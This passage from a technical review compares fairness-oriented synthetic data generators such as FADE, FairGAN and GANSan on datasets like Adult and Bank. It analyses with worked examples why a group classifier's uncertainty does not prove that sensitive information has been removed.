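The paper compares FADE with seven other generators. Three are not designed for fairness: a plain GAN, a plain diffusion model and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress records and reconstruct them. The other four are FairGAN, which trains its generator against a discriminator trained to detect the group; DECAF, which relies on a causal graph of the features; FDisCo, an existing debiasing method; and FLDGM, which combines FDisCo with a generator. The table averages the downstream classifier's results over the five test domains.

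| Generator | Adult: accuracy | Adult: equalised odds gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 83.3% | 0.26 | 82.9% | 0.12 |
| Plain GAN | 76.4% | 0.26 | 78.5% | 0.12 |
| Plain diffusion model | 84.3% | 0.23 | 82.7% | 0.12 |
| FairGAN | 79.0% | 0.13 | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| DECAF | 80.4% | 0.21 | 77.1% | 0.10 |
| FDisCo | 77.2% | 0.19 | 80.6% | 0.11 |
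| FLDGM | 61.5% | 0.24 | 74.5% | 0.13 |
| FADE | 84.6% | 0.12 | 80.8% | 0.06 |

FADE has the smallest gap on both datasets, but FairGAN comes within 0.01 of it each time. On Adult, the two also have the same demographic parity gap, 0.09. FADE's advantage over FairGAN is clearer in accuracy, where it leads by 5.6 points on Adult and 2.6 on Bank. FADE halves the plain diffusion model's gap on both datasets, losing no accuracy on Adult and about two points on Bank.

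The accuracy figures for Adult look less impressive when compared with a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Such a model would have no gap, and it would be right about 75% of the time on the whole dataset. It would be right roughly 82% of the time in this average, because the average counts the five racial groups equally and high incomes are rarer in most of the smaller ones. FADE beats that 82% by only about two points, and the other four fairness methods fall below it.

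The averages also hide differences between test domains. FADE's gap was 0.15 for White people, 0.18 for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 0.04 for the category "Other".

### Removing one component at a time

Lin and colleagues ran an ablation to find which part of FADE reduces the gap, since the comparison with other generators cannot show this. They removed one component at a time and repeated the experiment.

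| Version | Adult: accuracy | Adult: equalised odds gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 84.55% | 0.121 | 80.84% | 0.062 |
| Without entropy guidance | 85.17% | 0.204 | 82.45% | 0.104 |
| Without label guidance | 83.18% | 0.138 | 80.43% | 0.126 |
| Without the query set | 81.55% | 0.217 | 80.10% | 0.069 |

The second row is the best evidence for the uniform target in FADE. Setting λ to zero, with everything else unchanged, raises the gap from 0.121 to 0.204 on Adult and from 0.062 to 0.104 on Bank. Entropy guidance therefore reduces the gap by about 40% on both datasets, but it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on Adult and 1.6 on Bank. Lin and colleagues measured these gaps on real people from a domain not used in training, so the result does not depend on the group classifier's predictions on the synthetic records.

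However, removing the query set on Adult, or label guidance on Bank, widens the gap slightly more than removing entropy guidance does. Lin and colleagues suggest that without the query set, the group classifier identifies groups less accurately in the new domain, which makes the guidance less effective. That is plausible, but the query set also affects the diffusion model and the label classifier, so the experiment cannot separate the three effects.

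The test of label guidance has a similar problem. Without label guidance, the generator produces the labels together with the features. Lin and colleagues point out that these labels can be wrong, but the shares of high and low earners may also change, because nobody fixes them in advance. Either could widen the gap.

### What the generated records still reveal

The synthetic records can still carry group information even when the gap in the downstream classifier's predictions shrinks. Lin and colleagues examine the records themselves in two ways, but neither shows conclusively whether any group information remains.

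One is D_fair, the difference between the average generated record's distance from the average real man and its distance from the average real woman. Lin and colleagues treat a smaller value as fairer. FADE had the lowest D_fair among the fairness methods on all three datasets.

D_fair compares only averages, so a generator can get a perfect result without hiding anyone's group. Suppose the average man and the average woman in Adult are a distance d apart. A faithful copy of Adult is two thirds men, so its average lies d/3 from the men's and 2d/3 from the women's, and D_fair is d/3. If a copy has equal numbers of men and women, its average is halfway between theirs and D_fair is zero, yet every record reveals its group as clearly as before. D_fair is also zero when the generated average is equally far from both groups but nowhere near either.

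The other check projects the records onto a single axis and plots their distribution. On Adult's White domain, FADE's average again falls between those of the two real groups, so the same objection applies. The generated records also cover a wider range than the real ones. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that FADE generalises beyond its training data, but it could equally mean that strong guidance produces unrealistic combinations of features. The downstream classifier's accuracy tests for this only indirectly.

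The usual concern with guidance is that it makes the output less varied. *Debias Anything* (2026) raises this concern about methods that use classifier guidance to debias image generators. It proposes adding a separate diversity term to the guidance and reports more varied images at similar levels of fairness.

### Frozen, updated and fresh classifiers

Testing directly for leakage requires a classifier that was not used for guidance. FADE's group classifier stays frozen while guidance changes the records, so the set of records it is uncertain about is fixed. Some of these records lack signs of a person's sex. Others still contain such signs, but the classifier uses them incorrectly or not at all. The gradient of log H does not distinguish between the two kinds, and it may move a record toward the second when that requires less change.

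Ho and Salimans (2022) raised this concern about guidance in general in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They observed that a sampler following a classifier's gradient can be seen as attacking it adversarially, by finding changes that alter the classifier's output without a matching change in the content. Dhariwal and Nichol's early images may be an example, since the classifier gave them about a 50% probability of belonging to a class they did not resemble. FADE's diffusion model counteracts such changes by pulling each record back towards realistic values, but a λ of 100, the largest value that Lin and colleagues tested, weights the entropy term heavily against that pull.

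MaxEnt-ARL keeps retraining its group classifier while the encoder learns. If the encoder moves group information to a part of the representation that the classifier does not use, the classifier can learn to use it, and the encoder then has to hide the information there too. FADE freezes its classifier, so it lacks this protection, but it is simpler because generation needs no further training.

A newly trained group classifier could show how much this matters, but Lin and colleagues do not report one in their main text. Such a classifier also cannot be trained on the synthetic records, because they have no group labels. The generator is defined as outputting features, a group and a label, but the sampling equations produce only features for a chosen label, and no step assigns a group. The downstream classifier can still be trained, since it does not need group labels.

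Researchers could get around this by training several new group classifiers of different types on real records and applying them to FADE's output. If these classifiers were confident about records that left the frozen one unsure, guidance would have exploited the frozen classifier's errors. A generator that also produces the group allows a more direct test. *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (2024), which proposes another fair diffusion method, uses a criterion of this kind, treating the sensitive attribute as unpredictable from the synthetic data if a classifier has a high error rate when predicting it for real records.

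No independent replication of FADE seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest test of the uniform target against fresh classifiers comes from face recognition, where systems store a list of numbers, called a template, for each person. These numbers also reveal gender and ethnicity. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformation of the templates to maximise the entropy of a group classifier. Unlike FADE, it keeps updating the classifier, using templates from earlier steps as well as current ones, because the transformation could otherwise move gender into directions that the classifier no longer uses.

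The transformation could raise entropy without removing any information by squeezing all the templates close together, which makes them hard for the classifier to tell apart even though the differences between them remain. Öztürk and colleagues also rescale the templates before classification so that squeezing has no effect.

They measure leakage by training four types of new classifier on the transformed templates, testing them on people whose templates were not used in training, and reporting the result of the most successful one. At a gender leakage of at most 52.5%, where 50% is chance, their templates still matched 82.4% of genuine pairs of photos, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. They attribute this lead to the starting point of the training and to a term that preserves similarity between photos of the same person, not to entropy. They also found, across the methods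 they compared, that a classifier trained afterwards can still predict the attribute when the one used in training is at chance.

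## What an uncertain classifier proves: a worked example

Lin and colleagues conclude that records are free of sensitive information if FADE's classifier is uncertain about them. The intuition behind the method is the converse, that the classifier will be uncertain about records free of sensitive information, and this does not imply their conclusion. Small invented datasets show where the inference fails, because every probability in them is known exactly.

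### Leakage as mutual information

Let A be the group and X the record. *Mutual information* measures how much seeing the record reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X)

H(A) is the entropy of the base rate, which is 1 bit for two equal groups. H(A|X) is the average entropy that remains once the record is known. Calculating it requires the true probability of each group among all records with the same features. The mutual information is zero exactly when record and group are independent, and it equals H(A) when the group can always be determined from the record. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) shows that H(A|X) sets a minimum error rate for guessing the group from the data alone, whatever the classifier.

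Outside invented examples, nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers train a group classifier instead and look at its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true group. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, prove that

loss = H(A|X) + average divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's output

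The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore never smaller than H(A|X), and H(A) − loss is never larger than the mutual information. As Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021) point out in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, the loss gives only a lower bound on leakage. A low loss proves that the data reveal the group, but a high loss may only mean that the classifier is poor.

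The entropy of the classifier's output gives no bound on the leakage. In an invented dataset of 50 men and 50 women, a single yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 40 of the men and 10 of the women. The true probability of "man" is 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.2 for a "no", so H(A|X) is 0.72 bits and the leakage is 0.28 bits. Five classifiers could give the more likely group the following probabilities.

| Classifier | Probability for the likelier group | Loss | H(A) − loss | Output entropy | H(A) − output entropy |
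|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 1.92 | −0.92 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The leakage is 0.28 bits in every row because the data do not change. The estimate from the loss never exceeds this value. The estimate from the output entropy is far too low for the cautious classifier and more than three times the true value for the overconfident one.

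The weakness of the zero-sum game is that the reversed classifier has the highest loss even though its answers are as informative as the correct classifier's. *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019), which trains a generator to disguise people's locations, avoids this problem by using mutual information as the training objective, since mutual information doesn't change when the labels are swapped.

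### A classifier too simple to detect the group

The constant classifier in the table ignores its input, a fault that training would normally correct. In the next invented dataset, however, training produces a constant classifier. The dataset has 100 people and two yes-or-no features. The group is the *exclusive-or* of the two features, so a person is a woman if exactly one feature is "yes".

| First feature | Second feature | Group | People |
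|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Men | 25 |
| No | Yes | Women | 25 |
| Yes | No | Women | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | Men | 25 |

Neither feature alone gives any information about the group, since half of the people with a "yes" in either column are women. A search for proxies that tests one feature at a time, like Sharma's search on the Adult dataset, would flag neither. Together the two features determine the group, so H(A|X) is zero and the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum.

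A logistic regression computes the score b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and converts it into a probability. The two kinds of women have the scores b + w₁ and b + w₂, and the two kinds of men have b and b + w₁ + w₂. Both pairs average b + (w₁ + w₂)/2, so women and men have the same average score whatever the weights. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same average features, as women and men do here. The best constant is the base rate, here 0.5. The fully trained logistic regression outputs 0.5 for everyone, with maximal entropy and a loss of 1 bit, even though x₁ and x₂ together determine each person's group.

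*LEACE* also introduces a method that changes representations as little as possible to make the group averages match. The method would leave these 100 records unchanged because their group averages already match.

Even a linear rule can treat the two groups differently here. If a lender approves everyone with at least one "yes", it approves all 50 women and 25 of the 50 men, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. Guessing "woman" for everyone approved and "man" for everyone else would be right for 75 of the 100 people. Logistic regression does not learn this rule because cross-entropy penalises its mistakes too heavily. With b = −0.5 and both weights at 1, the loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than the constant's. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) similarly concludes that when a concept is hidden from log-linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, information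 about it may still leak even if the model that later uses the data is itself log-linear.

The same theorem undermines a common test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that if someone applies LEACE to a dataset and then fits a linear group classifier to the same data, the classifier's AUC is 0.5 by construction, so the result is not evidence about leakage in new data.

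Xu, Zhao and colleagues define *usable information* relative to a family of classifiers, as the amount by which the best classifier in the family can lower its loss by using the record. In the exclusive-or data, it is zero for logistic regressions and 1 bit for decision trees. Processing a record can never increase its mutual information with the group, but it can increase the usable information, much as decrypting a message makes its content readable. For example, adding a third column that records whether the two features differ would let a logistic regression identify everyone's group.

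More flexible classifiers can also miss group information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained representations of the Adult, German credit and Heritage datasets to hide the sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. In tests, the representations hid it well from that family but leaked information about it to other families.

### Unequal groups

When one group is larger, the uniform target creates a problem that a more powerful classifier does not solve. Suppose a dataset has 200 men and 100 women. For a record that reveals nothing about gender, the correct probability of "man" is the base rate, 2/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Optimising for the uniform target still changes this record until the classifier's output is 1/2.

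By Bayes' rule, the odds that a record belongs to a man are the odds in the population multiplied by how much more typical the record is of men than of women:

P(man | x) / P(woman | x) = 2 × P(x | man) / P(x | woman)

When the classifier outputs 1/2, the left side is 1. If that output is correct, P(x | woman) is twice P(x | man), so the record is twice as likely among women as among men.

Suppose a feature is "yes" for 50 of the 200 men and 50 of the 100 women in a dataset. Half of the 100 people with a "yes" are men, so the classifier should give a probability of 1/2 that such a person is a man, and the entropy is 1 bit. Of the 200 people with a "no", 150 are men, so the probability should be 3/4 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. A generator that maximises entropy would therefore produce only "yes" records, although women are twice as likely as men to have a "yes". Adult has a similar ratio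 of men to women, so if FADE's group classifier is accurate, guidance there should favour records about twice as typical of women as of men.

The distortion grows with the imbalance. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which 95% of people belong to the majority. The representation is a single bit, which is 1 for about 3% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The correct probability of "minority" is 3% when the bit is 0 and 40% when it is 1. Both are below one half, so a classifier that names the likelier group always names the majority, and its accuracy doesn't reveal the leakage. The entropy is 0.20 bits when the bit is 0 and 0.97 bits when it is 1. Maximising entropy would therefore set the bit to 1 for everyone, although that value is nearly 13 times as common in the minority as in the majority.

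Unequal groups also contradict a corollary in the theory of MaxEnt-ARL. Roy and Boddeti state that, if the sensitive attribute is independent of the task, the optimal encoder makes the best group classifier's output uniform. But that classifier outputs the true probabilities, which must average to each group's share of the data. In the invented dataset, 100 people have a 1/2 probability of being men and 200 have a 3/4 probability, which gives 50 + 150 = 200 men. If all 300 had a probability of 1/2, there would have to be 150 men. The corollary can therefore hold only for groups of equal size.

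The proof leaves this out because it keeps the classifier fixed and lets its output probabilities take any values that add up to 1. When the average prediction has to match the base rate, the average entropy is highest if every record's prediction is the base rate, because entropy is concave. If the classifier in MaxEnt-ARL were always optimal, maximising its entropy would therefore lead to an output of 2/3 for everyone and remove the group information, even though the stated target is 1/2. The distortion appears when the classifier lags behind the encoder or, as in FADE, stays frozen.

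### Two repairs

One fix is to make the entropy peak at the base rate. Off-centred entropy, the formula behind Klein and Nabi's focal entropy, can do this by rescaling the probabilities so that the peak falls at a chosen prediction. With the peak at 2/3, a prediction of 2/3 scores 1 bit, a prediction of 1/2 scores 0.95 bits, and a certain prediction still scores zero.

The other repair is to train the classifier on equal numbers of men and women, or to count each woman twice. The factor of 2 then disappears from Bayes' rule, and an output of 1/2 means a record is equally typical of both groups. In the invented dataset, the balanced classifier would output 1/3 for a "yes", so "yes" would no longer be the ideal answer under guidance. If the classifier outputs the correct probabilities, the two repairs have the same target.

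Research on adversarial debiasing provides evidence on the second repair. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained a network to predict income on the Adult dataset and used gradient reversal to hide each person's sex from a group classifier. They trained the group classifier on 2,000 records with either equal numbers of men and women or the dataset's original proportions. The balanced sample improved every fairness measure much more than the original proportions did, and its results varied less over ten runs, but it also reduced accuracy.

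*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) found no such benefit from giving more weight to the rarer group within each class when training the group classifiers, for example to male nurses in a set of biographies where 87% of the nurses are women. The weighting did not improve the trade-off between performance and fairness in any setting on two datasets. The two findings may be compatible, because Beutel and colleagues gained fairness but lost accuracy, and a stronger adversarial weight on unbalanced data could perhaps have had the same effect.

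Madras and colleagues balance the groups in the classifier's objective instead. They average its performance within each group and then combine the averages, so a small group counts as much as a large one. In their one-bit example, the best classifier now separates the two values of the bit and scores 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete leakage). They prove that this score is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no decision based on the representation. The guarantee requires the best possible classifier, so a low score from a weak one is falsely reassuring here too.

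### Ambiguous faces and balanced batches

A set of images can also be called "fair" if it shows equal numbers of men and women, which is a different goal from making each image ambiguous. This example uses three invented batches of 100 faces. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct group when a face is clearly male or female, and 0.5 to each group when it is ambiguous.

| Batch | Mean entropy per face | Mean prediction for "man" | Entropy of the mean prediction |
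|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clearly male, 50 clearly female | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 ambiguous | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90 clearly male, 10 clearly female | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The difference arises because the mean entropy per face is the average of the entropies of the individual predictions, while the last column gives the entropy of the average prediction. In the third batch, the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, which has an entropy of 0.49 bits.

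FADE and MaxEnt-ARL maximise the entropy of individual predictions, so the second batch best meets their objective. The entropy of the mean prediction measures balance and is the same for the first two batches. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from it gives the mutual information between a face and the group the classifier assigns to it. Although the first batch is balanced, it has the most mutual information, at 0.92 bits, compared with zero in the second and 0.41 in the third.

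The Inception Score, a standard measure of image generators, combines the same two quantities. It is higher when a classifier recognises each image with confidence and when the batch covers many classes. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) explains that the score is a function of this mutual information and runs from 1 to the number of classes. With a gender classifier, it would be 1.89 for the balanced batch, 1.33 for the mostly male one and 1, the worst possible value, for the ambiguous one. A researcher who wants varied, recognisable people should therefore avoid the uniform target for individual images.

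Some image methods instead guide the distribution of attributes across a batch. *Balancing Act* (2024) did this with a diffusion model that had drawn mostly women, and the guided model produced almost equal numbers of men and women. In an example from *Debias Anything*, the unguided model drew five men and one woman for the prompt "A face of a doctor". Guidance changed only two images, turning the men that the classifier already rated closest to the boundary into women, and all six doctors still had a recognisable gender.

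For a table of loan applicants, the ambiguous batch may be the right goal, since the purpose is to stop a model from inferring sex. But even then, a uniform average prediction is not evidence of success, because a table with equal numbers of obvious men and obvious women gives the same average.

### When maximal entropy is enough

Maximal entropy implies that no group information remains if three conditions hold. The classifier must output the true probability of each group given the whole record. The groups must be equally large, or one of the two repairs must correct for their sizes. Finally, the entropy must be maximal for every record, because a uniform average over a batch is not enough. Each group's probability is then the same for every record, so record and group are independent and no later processing can recover the group.

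The first condition is stricter than calibration, the usual check on a classifier's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among the records to which it gives a 50% probability of "woman", half are women. The logistic regression on the exclusive-or data is perfectly calibrated. The probabilities must also be correct for the debiased records, where the relation between features and group may differ from the original data.

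"The whole record" includes anything else the recipient will have, such as the label. If the second column of the exclusive-or data were the income label, a classifier that saw only the first column would correctly output 0.5 for everyone, but anyone with both columns would know each person's group. He et al. found a weaker version of this in hospital data. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from chest X-ray representations meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the representations still revealed who had a tube, even though an attacker with only the representations did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone.

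A fresh classifier can show that the first condition fails but not that it holds, because its loss gives only a lower bound on leakage. Proving that little information is left requires an upper bound. Colombo and colleagues derive one by adding back an estimate of the divergence between the classifier's output and the true probabilities. But they must train another network to estimate this divergence, and they acknowledge that the result may then not be a strict bound.

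When a classifier meets all three conditions only approximately, its mean entropy doesn't show how the leakage is spread across records. Suppose the groups are equal, the probabilities are correct and the mean entropy is 0.97 bits, leaving 0.03 bits of leakage. Every record might have a prediction of 0.6 for one of the groups, so guessing the more likely group would be right 60% of the time. Or about 97% of the records might reveal nothing, while the other 3% reveal their group completely.

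## FairGAN: an adversary that guesses the group of generated records

Adversarial debiasing lets the group classifier adapt as the records change, whereas FADE keeps it frozen. In 2018, Xu and colleagues applied this idea to synthetic records with FairGAN, which Lin and colleagues describe as the first method for generating fair data.

### One generator and two discriminators

Besides random noise, FairGAN's generator receives a group, drawn at its real base rate, and produces features x and an outcome y for a person in that group. Discriminator D₁ sees the features, the outcome and the group s, and estimates the probability that the record is real. Discriminator D₂ sees only the features and outcome of generated records and estimates the probability that the generator had received "man". D₂ is therefore a group classifier. The full objective is

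min over generator, max over D₁ and D₂, of V₁ + λ · V₂

V₁ = average of log D₁(x, y, s) over real records + average of log(1 − D₁(x, y, s)) over generated records

V₂ = average of log D₂(x, y) over generated men + average of log(1 − D₂(x, y)) over generated women

V₁ is the usual GAN objective, V₂ is the zero-sum game used for image representations, and λ sets the weight of fairness relative to realism. Because V₂ averages over men and women separately, FairGAN avoids the distortion that unequal group sizes cause under the uniform target.

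When both discriminators are the best possible, the generator minimises the following quantity, apart from a constant:

2 · JSD(real records, generated records) + 2λ · JSD(generated men, generated women)

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1 bit. The second divergence equals the mutual information between record and group when the population has equal numbers of men and women, so with an ideal D₂ the game would penalise leakage directly.

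The two divergences cannot both be zero if the groups differ in the real data. The first is zero only if generated men resemble real men and generated women resemble real women, and the second only if generated men and women resemble each other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that training settles on a compromise. However, the compromise leaves some leakage at any finite λ. Suppose half of a population are men, and a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 80% of real men and 20% of real women. The best generator then produces these shares of "yes":

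| λ | Generated men | Generated women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% |

A small difference between the generated groups lowers the first divergence in proportion to the difference, but raises the second only in proportion to its square. The generator's loss is therefore always lower with a small difference than with none.

### ε-fairness

Xu and colleagues test the data itself with *ε-fairness*, a criterion that Michael Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015. A dataset is ε-fair if every classifier that predicts the group from the features has a balanced error rate above ε. The dataset is fairer the closer ε can get to 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Because the definition covers every possible classifier, testing a single one gives only an upper limit on ε. Xu and colleagues tested just a linear support vector machine (SVM), which can separate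 the groups only with a flat boundary.

The criterion involves neither an outcome nor a model that predicts one, so *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* uses it to evaluate generated faces. A classifier trained to recognise race in faces sampled with the switching mechanism had a balanced error rate of 55% on real photos, compared with 8.5% when the training faces came from ordinary sampling. The higher error may mean that the faces contain no signs of race, or that they contain signs that real photos lack. The classifiers in these experiments mostly reached 100% accuracy on their own training images, which could reflect such signs or memorisation. Testing them on further synthetic images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

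### Results on Adult

Xu and colleagues trained FairGAN for 2,000 passes through the Adult dataset with D₁ alone, then another 2,000 with both discriminators, setting λ to 1. They generated five datasets with each method, trained classifiers on the synthetic records without the sex column, and tested them on real records. These are the averages for a linear SVM.

| Training data | Income gap between the sexes in the data | Accuracy on real people | Demographic parity gap on real people |
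|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.199 | 84.7% | 0.178 |
| Plain GAN | 0.180 | 83.6% | 0.171 |
| GAN with a random sex column | 0.003 | 83.4% | 0.158 |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 82.2% | 0.046 |

The random sex column almost removes the income gap from the data but barely reduces the classifier's gap. FairGAN reduces the classifier's gap by about three quarters. The classifier is 2.5 points less accurate with FairGAN's records than with real data, and about one point less accurate with a plain GAN's. FairGAN's records are also slightly further from the real distribution than the plain GAN's, at 0.0208 compared with 0.0198 on Xu and colleagues' distance measure.

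The balanced error rate for predicting sex rose from 0.154 on real records to 0.386 on FairGAN's. This is a large improvement, but the SVM was still right about 61% of the time on average across the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might have done better. The parity gap also varied a lot across the five datasets. Its standard deviation was 0.042, almost as large as the average gap, so a single run could remove nearly all of the disparity or leave about half of it.

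### GANSan: altering real records

FairGAN generates records of fictional people, so it cannot remove group information from a real person's record. *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing* (Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues, 2019) proposes GANSan for this purpose. Its sanitiser network takes a real record, including the group and outcome, adds random noise and returns an altered record without the sensitive column. One intended use is an app that would let job applicants alter their profiles before submitting them.

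A discriminator learns to predict the group from the altered record. The sanitiser minimises

α · (½ − balanced error rate) + (1 − α) · (change to the record)

Aïvodji and colleagues use the balanced error rate because the groups differ in size. Unlike accuracy, it is 0.5 at chance whatever the groups' proportions, so the sanitiser always has the same target. It also gives the error rates for women and men equal weight.

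As written, though, the loss keeps falling as the error rate rises above 0.5. It is therefore lowest when the discriminator is reliably wrong, as in the zero-sum game. Frequent retraining limits this problem, since the discriminator learns from 50 batches for every batch used to update the sanitiser.

In early trials, the sanitiser returned the same "median" profile for every input, which hid the group perfectly but made the data useless. Aïvodji and colleagues avoided this by minimising the change in each column separately instead of combining all the changes into one number.

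Aïvodji and colleagues tested GANSan with three types of classifier that were not used to train it. With α close to 1, the balanced error rates for predicting sex on Adult rose from 0.14–0.18 to 0.47–0.48. This is stronger evidence than FairGAN's test with a single SVM, but they also used these classifiers to choose the best stage of training, which may make the results look better than they are. On German credit, where the sensitive attribute was age, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had an error rate of 0.45 but an SVM had one of 0.32, so a test with gradient boosting alone would have missed much of the leakage.

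Some people's records no longer resembled the originals. One of the most heavily altered records changed from describing a divorced 42-year-old from Jamaica with a doctorate to describing a married 50-year-old "husband" from Peru with a bachelor's degree.

The altered records also make poor training data for models that will be used on real people. Gradient boosting trained on them was 72% accurate on unaltered Adult records, compared with 86% when trained on the originals. Predicting a low income for everyone would score about 75%. GANSan did better when a model trained on original data received altered profiles. Accuracy was 83%, and the demographic parity gap fell from 0.17 to 0.04.

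Even this result may be too optimistic. The sanitiser takes each person's true outcome as input and can encode it in the other columns, but a job applicant has no outcome to enter yet. This encoding could also explain why accuracy rose from 86% to 91% when Aïvodji and colleagues trained and tested a model on altered features with the original outcomes.

### Adversarial and entropy signals compared

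FairGAN and FADE both use a group classifier to change what a generator produces, but they differ in several ways.

| | FairGAN | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Group classifier during debiasing | Keeps learning from generated records | Stays frozen after training on real records |
| Group label in the generator's update | Needed | Not needed |
| Effect of a confidently wrong prediction | Pushes the record further the same way | Pushes the record back towards uncertainty |
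| Changing the strength of debiasing | Requires retraining the generator | Requires only a new λ during sampling |

FairGAN's main advantage, like MaxEnt-ARL's, is that its adversary keeps learning. This helps only if the adversary, D₂, is flexible enough to find group information that the generator has moved to other columns.

FairGAN needs the group label because the generator lowers log D₂ for a man and log(1 − D₂) for a woman. This label is already available because the generator received it as an input, although training D₁ still requires real records with known groups. The generated records also have group labels, so researchers can train a new classifier on them directly, which they cannot do with FADE's unlabelled records.

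The two signals also act on different records. Let q be the probability the classifier gives to "man" for a generated man. FairGAN's generator lowers log q, which pushes the classifier's score down with a strength of 1 − q. The table compares this with the gradient of log H, which FADE uses.

| Probability of "man", q | Push in FairGAN | Push from log H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 towards "woman" | 0.81 towards "woman" |
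| 0.80 | 0.20 towards "woman" | 0.44 towards "woman" |
| 0.50 | 0.50 towards "woman" | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 towards "woman" | 0.44 towards "man" |
| 0.01 | 0.99 towards "woman" | 0.81 towards "man" |

FairGAN hardly changes the records that most clearly describe a man, and it pushes hardest on those that D₂ already confidently misclassifies. A common remedy in GAN training is to have the generator maximise log(1 − q) instead, which makes the strength of the push equal to q. The most obvious cases then get the strongest push. In both versions, the push is still 0.5 when D₂ is undecided, so the generator can overshoot. D₂ then learns the reversed pattern, and the generator has to change direction.

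This suggests that FairGAN should be harder to train stably, and the variation among Xu and colleagues' five datasets fits that. Lin and colleagues did not find the same variation when they ran FairGAN. On Adult's Asian and Pacific Islander domain, FairGAN's demographic parity gap was 0.142 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while FADE's was 0.170 with a standard deviation of 0.028. The published figures therefore do not establish that FADE is more stable, even though it avoids adversarial training.

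FADE is easier to adjust than FairGAN. A user can change the balance between fairness and realism by changing λ and sampling again, and hiding another attribute requires a new group classifier but not a new diffusion model. With FairGAN, either change requires retraining the generator.

### Adversarial generators as baselines in 2025 and 2026

FairGAN now rarely appears in comparisons, but Lin and colleagues include it. On Adult and Bank, it was nearly as fair as FADE but less accurate. On their third dataset, New York police stops, the equalised odds gap was 0.215 for FairGAN, 0.202 for FADE and 0.221 for a plain diffusion model, so neither fairness method improved much on the plain model.

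Other recent studies use later GANs, such as TabFairGAN. It still trains the generator against an adversary that judges realism, but replaces D₂ with a direct penalty on the difference in outcomes between groups. Its results therefore show how well fair GANs work in general, but don't test an adversary that guesses the group.

In *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues trained models on TabFairGAN's output for six datasets and tested them on real records. The demographic parity gap shrank on four datasets, by 56% on average. On Adult it fell from 0.178 to 0.043, but the AUC for predicting income also fell, from 0.93 to 0.83. On the other two, where favourable outcomes are rare, the gap grew, nearly doubling on Bank and rising from 0.046 to 0.181 on a larger census dataset.

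Panagiotou and colleagues also found male "wives" and female "husbands" in TabFairGAN's version of Adult, and in the output of most of the other generators they tested. Such records make relationship status a weaker proxy for sex, but they are unrealistic. FairGAN's objective both rewards and penalises them. A male "wife" makes the group harder for D₂ to guess, but D₁ also receives the group as input and can easily recognise the combination as fake.

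A penalty can also overcorrect. In *FairFinGAN*, Le Quy and colleagues applied TabFairGAN to Adult with race as the sensitive attribute. The rate of high incomes differed between the groups by 0.10 in the real data and by 0.75 in the opposite direction in the synthetic data. With sex as the sensitive attribute, a neural network trained on the synthetic data had no gap, but its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is what a model gets by giving everyone the same prediction.

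Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, report similarly uneven results for FairTGAN, another penalty-based GAN, using figures from FairTGAN's developers. To measure fairness, they divide the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions by the higher, so 1 means equality. FairTGAN raised this ratio from 0.31 to 0.55 on Adult, but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.34 on Bank and from 0.68 to 0.45 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants. Nagesh and colleagues' diffusion method averaged 0.70 over the three datasets, but its mean AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.82 for FairTGAN.

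## Changing how often each group appears: reweighting and batch guidance

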